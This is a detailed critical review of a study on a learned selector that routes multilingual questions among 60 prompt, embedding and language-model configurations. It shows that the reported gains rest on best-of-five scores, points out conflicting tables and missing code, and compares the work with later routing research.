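According to the 2024 preprint, 100 training passes over the offline data took 1.42 hours on four Nvidia A100 chips. That seems too fast for the method as described, in which training updates both the convolutional layers and Llama-2-70B. A hundred passes over 11,150 questions in that time would mean about 218 questions per second. At 50 tokens per question, updating a 70-billion-parameter model that quickly would require three to four times the chips' combined theoretical maximum speed. Perhaps the team used far fewer questions, or encoded each question once and trained only the convolutional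 layers. Either would be reasonable, but the authors do not mention doing so.

In the abstract of the 2024 preprint, the team claims better multilingual performance "without extensive training or fine-tuning". This is fair for the models that write the answers, which the team leaves unchanged, but the selector needs training on a large collection of paid-for answers. The 2025 paper calls the selector a "lightweight transformer". That may describe its convolutional layers, but the encoder in front of them is larger than Mixtral, which has about 47 billion parameters and is one of the models the selector chooses between. The encoder has to process each question before the chosen model can start its reply. This takes less computation than using the encoder's model to write an answer, because no text is generated, but it still takes about 140 gigabytes of memory at the usual 16 bits per parameter.

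The selector also does not account for how many model calls a strategy needs. It predicts only F1, so it will choose a strategy that makes four calls over one that makes a single call if the predicted score is a tenth of a point higher.

### Cheaper ways to choose

Choosing by language is much simpler. In *PolyPrompt*, Roll (2025) trained five artificial tokens for each of 15 languages. Tokens usually stand for pieces of text, but these are lists of numbers that don't correspond to any words. Training adjusts these numbers, but not the model's own parameters, so that the model answers more practice questions correctly. A small program detects the language of each question and puts that language's five tokens in front of the question.

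Roll tested the method on two Llama models with about one billion parameters each, using Global-MMLU's multiple-choice questions. For the version trained to follow instructions, one pass of training raised accuracy from 35.6% to 42.7% in Spanish and from 30.7% to 34.8% in Swahili. In Amharic, accuracy rose only from 26.7% to 27.7%, close to the 25% that guessing would give. English also improved, from 43.9% to 49.5%, so part of the gain probably came from learning the test format rather than handling a language better.

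PolyPrompt needs access to a model's internal calculations, so it would not work with GPT-4 Turbo, whose parameters are not public. The selector in the 2024 preprint needs only the model's answers. It can also choose different configurations for two questions in the same language. PolyPrompt gives every Telugu question the same five tokens, even though the best prompt strategy for Telugu differed between IndicQA and TyDiQA.

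Choosing for each question may not require a large encoder either. In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 21 methods of picking a language model for each question. One of the simplest, nearest neighbours, finds the training questions most similar to the new one and picks the model that did best on them. Its average accuracy over five benchmarks was 76.95%, compared with 77.01% for the best of the 21 methods and 74.70% for LinUCB, a contextual bandit. Replacing an encoder of 110 million parameters with one of 340 million added 0.13 percentage points. Combining the larger encoder with fine-tuning and 13 times as much training data added 1.24 points, which still left the selectors about 13 points below a perfect choice. Lu and colleagues conclude that these selectors mostly learn which models are strong in general, and miss the questions on which a model that is usually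 weaker would do better.

*LLMRouterBench* (2026), which compared methods across 33 models and 21 datasets, reached similar conclusions. Most methods performed alike, several recent ones did not reliably beat a simple baseline, and the choice of encoder made little difference. Both studies were about choosing a language model, not a prompt strategy, and the encoders that Lu and colleagues tested had at most about half a billion parameters, so the results do not rule out a benefit from Llama-2-70B. But Kumar and colleagues did not compare their selector with nearest neighbours or a smaller encoder, so there is no evidence that the selector needs such a large encoder.

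The closest recent counterpart is a multilingual selector with a much smaller encoder. In *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing*, Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues (2026) used the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B to encode mathematics problems in ten languages. For each of eight model set-ups, the selector predicts the chance of a correct answer from a weighted sum of the encoder's numbers. It then subtracts a penalty for cost and chooses the set-up with the highest result. The researchers trained it on 84,000 answers, five from each set-up to each of 2,100 prompts. The selector got 86.6% of the test answers right, against 85.9% for always using the strongest set-up, a difference within the margin of error. It also cut the estimated cost by 13%, which is outside the margin of error.

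Paganelli and colleagues also found that the scale of the predictions matters. A selector trained only on English problems got 80.8% right, and rescaling its predictions raised this to 85.0% without changing how it ranked the problems for any one model. The selector compares predictions across models, so if those for one model are too high, it will choose that model too often. The same could happen with the 60 predicted F1 scores in the 2024 preprint, and Kumar and colleagues do not report whether the predictions are equally accurate for all configurations.

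All of these selectors choose before the model answers. Wu and colleagues instead had the model answer each question twice, once in the source language and once through English, and trained small classifiers to pick between the answers. The classifiers choose without access to the correct answer and rely heavily on how many words the two answers share. Like the contextual bandit of 2023, this method attempts every question twice, but only the answer it picks counts. With DeepSeek-v3.1 on Global-MMLU, the better classifier reached 82.3%, 0.6 percentage points above always translating (81.7%). A perfect choice would have reached 88.3%, a gain of 6.6 points.

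## How much the per-question choice gained

Kumar and colleagues set aside 20% of each question set to test their selector, the network that predicts a score for each of the 60 configurations. They reported an improvement of 15–20% in the 2024 preprint and 10–15% in the 2025 paper. The tables of selector results are identical in the two versions, so the lower figure does not come from a new experiment. Kumar and colleagues do not show how they calculated either range.

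The tables compare the selector with two baselines. One picks a configuration at random for each question. The other answers every question with the single configuration that has the highest average score. The tables also give the maximum F1, which is the score for picking the best configuration for each question and would require knowing the correct answers.

| Test | First choice | Best of five | Maximum | Random choice | Best single |
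|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline, IndicQA, MLQA-F1 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Offline, TyDiQA, MLQA-F1 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Offline, IndicQA, GPTAnnotator-F1 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Offline, TyDiQA, GPTAnnotator-F1 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Online, IndicQA, MLQA-F1 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Online, TyDiQA, MLQA-F1 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
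| Online, IndicQA, GPTAnnotator-F1 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Online, TyDiQA, GPTAnnotator-F1 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.69 |

"First choice" (top-1 F1) is the score of the selector's top-ranked configuration. "Best of five" (top-5 F1) is the highest score among the selector's top five.

### First choice or best of five

Kumar and colleagues write that the selector beat random choice by 17% offline and the best single configuration by 11%. Online, they give 15% and 7%. They do not say which scores they used, but averaging the four tests in each phase gives a clear match. These are the average gains in points, calculated from the rounded scores above:

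| Comparison | First choice | Best of five | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline, over random choice | 9.5 | 16.5 | 17 |
| Offline, over best single | 3.5 | 10.5 | 11 |
| Online, over random choice | 13.3 | 15.5 | 15 |
| Online, over best single | 5.0 | 7.3 | 7 |

The reported gains are for the best of five answers to each question. A user could not get that score, because the system would have to produce five answers and then identify the correct one. The baselines get only one attempt per question, so this comparison has the same flaw as the one for the 2023 bandit. The system's first choice beats the best single configuration by 3.5 points offline and 5 points online.

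The headline could also mean relative improvement. On IndicQA, an MLQA-F1 of 0.60 is 18% higher than 0.51, within the 15–20% range. But no other test on either question set reaches 15%, and the average relative gain is about 7% offline and 10% online.

Much of the average comes from that one test. The selector's first choice gains 9 points on IndicQA out of a possible 13 offline when scored by MLQA-F1, but 1 point out of a possible 11 when scored by GPTAnnotator-F1, which accepts more wordings. So the selector may have partly learned which configurations tend to reproduce the reference's wording, rather than which ones answer correctly. Kumar and colleagues do not discuss the difference.

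Missing the best configuration often lowers the score only a little, evidently because many configurations give answers that score about the same. The selector's first choice was the best configuration by MLQA-F1 for 41% of IndicQA questions offline and only 29% online, yet it scored 0.60 in both settings.

The online results don't show how much the selector learned online. On TyDiQA, its GPTAnnotator-F1 rose from 0.56 offline to 0.73 online, but the best single configuration's score also rose, from 0.54 to 0.69. A fixed configuration cannot learn, so the questions or the scoring must have changed. The 2024 preprint is also unclear about which questions the team used for the online comparison. It describes a comparison "on 20% online adaptation set", the questions on which the selector had just trained, but then refers to an "online test phase". If the team tested on the adaptation questions,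 the online scores partly reflect memorization.

### New languages and new questions

In a separate experiment, the team left Kannada, Tamil and Telugu out of offline training on IndicQA and used them for online training, so the selector had already trained on all three languages by the time of the test. In another experiment, the team trained the selector offline on IndicQA, then gave it 15 passes over 20% of TyDiQA.

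| Test | First choice | Best of five | Maximum | Random choice | Best single |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kannada | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Tamil | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Telugu | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| From IndicQA to TyDiQA | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

Kumar and colleagues say the selector outperforms both baselines in every language. This holds for the best of five but not for the first choice, which is 2 points above the best single configuration in Tamil and Telugu but 1 point below it in Kannada. If the test again used 20% of the questions, it had 300 to 400 per language, and differences this small could be due to chance. The paper gives no margins of error.

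The results were worse after the move to TyDiQA. Sitaram and colleagues report gains of 11% over random choice and 7% over the best single configuration, but these gains again match the best of five. The first choice is only 2 points above random choice and 2 points below the best single configuration.

The maximum and both baselines here match those in the online MLQA-F1 test on TyDiQA, so the two results are probably comparable. The selector's first choice scored 0.51 with offline training on TyDiQA, compared with 0.43 with offline training on IndicQA. The 8-point difference is the benefit of collecting answers from all 60 configurations for the new questions, which online adaptation is meant to avoid. One fixed configuration would have worked better, although a developer would still need some test questions to identify it.

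The selector's five top-ranked configurations did include a very good one, since the best of the five equals the maximum. Paganelli and colleagues found a similar problem with their own selector. Predictors trained only on English still separated easier problems from harder ones in nine other languages, but their predicted chances of success no longer matched the actual success rates. Training on all ten languages, with the same total number of examples, reduced that mismatch by 38–69%, depending on the model. Kumar and colleagues' selector may likewise have scored some configurations too high on TyDiQA.

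### Scores that do not fit together

Some single configurations in the appendix average higher than the maximum F1 in the selector tables, which is impossible if both cover the same questions. On TyDiQA, the offline maximum MLQA-F1 is 0.54, while GPT-4 Turbo averages 0.64 with source-language prompts alone. On IndicQA, the maximum GPTAnnotator-F1 is 0.69, while GPT-4 Turbo averages 0.80 with translation through English. For Kannada, the maximum is 0.47, and GPT-4 Turbo scores 0.48 with source-language prompts.

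The selector tables may cover different questions from the others, but Kumar and colleagues do not say so. A random 20% of TyDiQA would be more than 1,000 questions, so its average should rarely differ from the full set's by more than about 3 points. The difference is also unlikely to come from averaging over questions in one table and over languages in the other. With source-language prompts, GPT-4 Turbo scored below 0.63 only in Arabic and Russian. Arabic has less than a fifth of the questions, so Russian would need more than half of them to bring the average down to 0.54.

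A discrepancy in the IndicQA scores matters more because it affects the selector's largest gain. The best single configuration is listed at 0.51 by MLQA-F1, but elsewhere in the paper, GPT-4 Turbo scores 0.58 with Cohere's embedding model, apparently using one prompt strategy throughout. That is one of the 60 configurations, so the best one should score at least 0.58 on the same questions. Against that baseline, the selector's first choice would gain 2 points instead of 9. GPT-4 Turbo with OpenAI's default embedding model also scores 0.51, so the team may have used that as the baseline by mistake.

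A different sample of questions could also explain the lower baseline, but the score for random choice makes this less likely. The 15 configurations with OpenAI's default embedding model average 0.34 in the main results, or 0.39 without Mixtral, the weakest language model. Random choice in the selector tables scores 0.46. A harder or easier sample would normally move both baselines in the same direction, but here the best single configuration scores lower than expected and random choice scores higher.

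Two of the accuracy figures also appear to conflict. On TyDiQA, by GPTAnnotator-F1, the selector's first choice was the best configuration for 62% of questions offline, but its top five included the best one for only 55%. The top five always include the first choice, so at least one figure must be wrong unless the two measures have different definitions. The 2025 paper repeats both figures.

### The comparison with fine-tuned models

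In the 2025 paper, Kumar and colleagues also claim that their system outperforms models fine-tuned for Indian languages "by over 4x". Two of these models, Navarasa and Aryabhatta, had further training on more than ten Indian languages and averaged an F1 of 0.10 on IndicQA. Ambari, a Kannada model, and Airavata, a Hindi model, scored below 0.05. Kumar and colleagues compare these results with F1 scores of 0.60 to 0.70 for their own system.

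The selector accounts for little of the ratio, which mostly reflects the difference between the underlying models. Navarasa, for example, is based on Gemma, Google's family of small open models. GPT-4 Turbo with source-language prompts scored 0.51, already five times as much as Navarasa and Aryabhatta, and random choice scored 0.46, more than four times as much. The selector's first choice raises the ratio to about six.

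Sitaram and colleagues' example for Kannada has the same problem as their other figures. They report 0.46 for their system "without prior training" and less than 0.02 for Ambari, but 0.46 is the best of five, and the selector had already trained online on Kannada. The selector's first choice scored 0.44, and random choice scored 0.37.

A score near zero is surprising when the prompt includes a passage containing the answer. The fine-tuned models may have given long answers or answered in the wrong language, either of which would lower an overlap score. Kumar and colleagues do not describe the prompts they used for these models or analyse the errors. Other specialised models have done much better on IndicQA. In MEGA, the Indian-language model MuRIL scored 47.7 out of 100. If the two studies scored answers in the same way, the selector's 0.60 would be about a quarter higher than MuRIL's score,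 not four times as high.

### Limitations, code and replication

The limitations section is brief and almost the same in the 2024 and 2025 versions. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the system is "still not fully inclusive" and that the best prompt strategies and embedding models may differ between datasets. They leave larger datasets and tasks other than question answering to future research. They do not mention the best-of-five scores, the conflicts between tables or the cost of collecting answers from 60 configurations.

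In the 2024 preprint, the team says it is providing its source code, with a footnote that it "will be released soon". The 2025 paper omits this promise and links to no repository. Neither Kumar and colleagues' online record for the preprint nor its Microsoft page has a code link. The preprint carries a report number from Microsoft Research India's *Project VeLLM*, a programme to make language models useful in more languages and cultures. That project has ended, and its website is now an archive.

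As of December 2026, the study appears to have no public code, independent replication or published criticism. The 2025 paper names the exact versions of the language models, which would help anyone trying to repeat the study. But without the code, the data split or the 60 scores for each question, outsiders cannot check which baseline the team used or resolve the conflicts between the tables.

### Later tests of learned selection

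Later studies have tested parts of the idea, usually the choice of language model or prompt strategy alone. The closest is by Wu and colleagues, whose classifier picks between a source-language answer and one produced through English. They trained it on 10% of Global-MMLU, then used it on the rest of that test and on four others. These are the results with DeepSeek-v3.1, as percentages of correct answers:

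| Test | Always translate | Learned choice | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global-MMLU | 81.7 | 82.3 | 88.3 |
| MMLU-ProX | 77.7 | 77.9 | 82.6 |
| XQuAD | 87.1 | 87.6 | 91.7 |
| mCSQA | 33.4 | 33.8 | 39.9 |
| XCOPA | 95.3 | 95.7 | 98.2 |

The learned choice beat always translating on every test, and the advantage was statistically significant across languages, tests and two language models. Unlike Kumar and colleagues' selector, it stayed ahead of the fixed strategies on new question sets. Its task was also easier because it could compare the two finished answers. Even so, it gained less than one percentage point on each test, or 4–14% of what a perfect choice would have gained. Kumar and colleagues' selector was in the same range when measured offline by GPTAnnotator-F1, achieving 9% of the possible gain on IndicQA and 11% on TyDiQA.

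The classifier helped most in Yoruba, where it raised accuracy on Global-MMLU from 61.6% with translation to 63.7%. Letting the language model choose its own prompt strategy did not work as well. Llama-3.3-70B scored 82.8% on Global-MMLU when it chose for itself, compared with 84.0% when it always used translation.

Paganelli and colleagues' multilingual selector did not clearly beat its strongest model on accuracy either, although it reduced the estimated cost. Such savings may be a better reason to use a selector than higher scores.

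A table that assigns one model to each type of task may achieve much of what a learned selector can. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, Lee (2026) gave 14 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 294 questions in Korean, English and Hindi, covering seven types of task such as mathematics and coding. Lee ran every question twice and counted a model as correct only if it was right both times. On 29 questions, the best single model failed and another model succeeded. Assigning models by task type recovered 21 of these, and also assigning them by language recovered 2 more, leaving 6 for a selector that looks at individual questions.

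Lee chose the models for the table using the test questions, so these figures probably overstate how well the table performs. There were also only 14 questions for each combination of task and language. But the repeated run does show how much a score can vary with nothing changed. The best single model answered 249 questions correctly in one run and 252 in the other, a difference of one percentage point. The gain from Kumar and colleagues' selector on IndicQA by GPTAnnotator-F1 is also one point. Their larger test set should reduce this kind of variation, but they report no repeated runs and do not measure it.

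Larger comparisons, mostly in English, also show how much the choice of baseline matters. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists average scores from *LLMRouterBench*. Random choice scored 48.79, the best single model 68.01 and the best selector 71.94. The best selector gained 23 points over random choice but only 4 over the best single model. Choosing one model for each dataset after seeing the results scored 73.10, higher than any selector that chose for each question. A perfect choice for every question would have scored 91.64.

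Lu and colleagues found that the trained selectors did no better than the simple nearest-neighbours method on difficult questions, where choosing the right model matters most. The trained selectors were also barely better at ranking the models that would answer correctly above those that would not.
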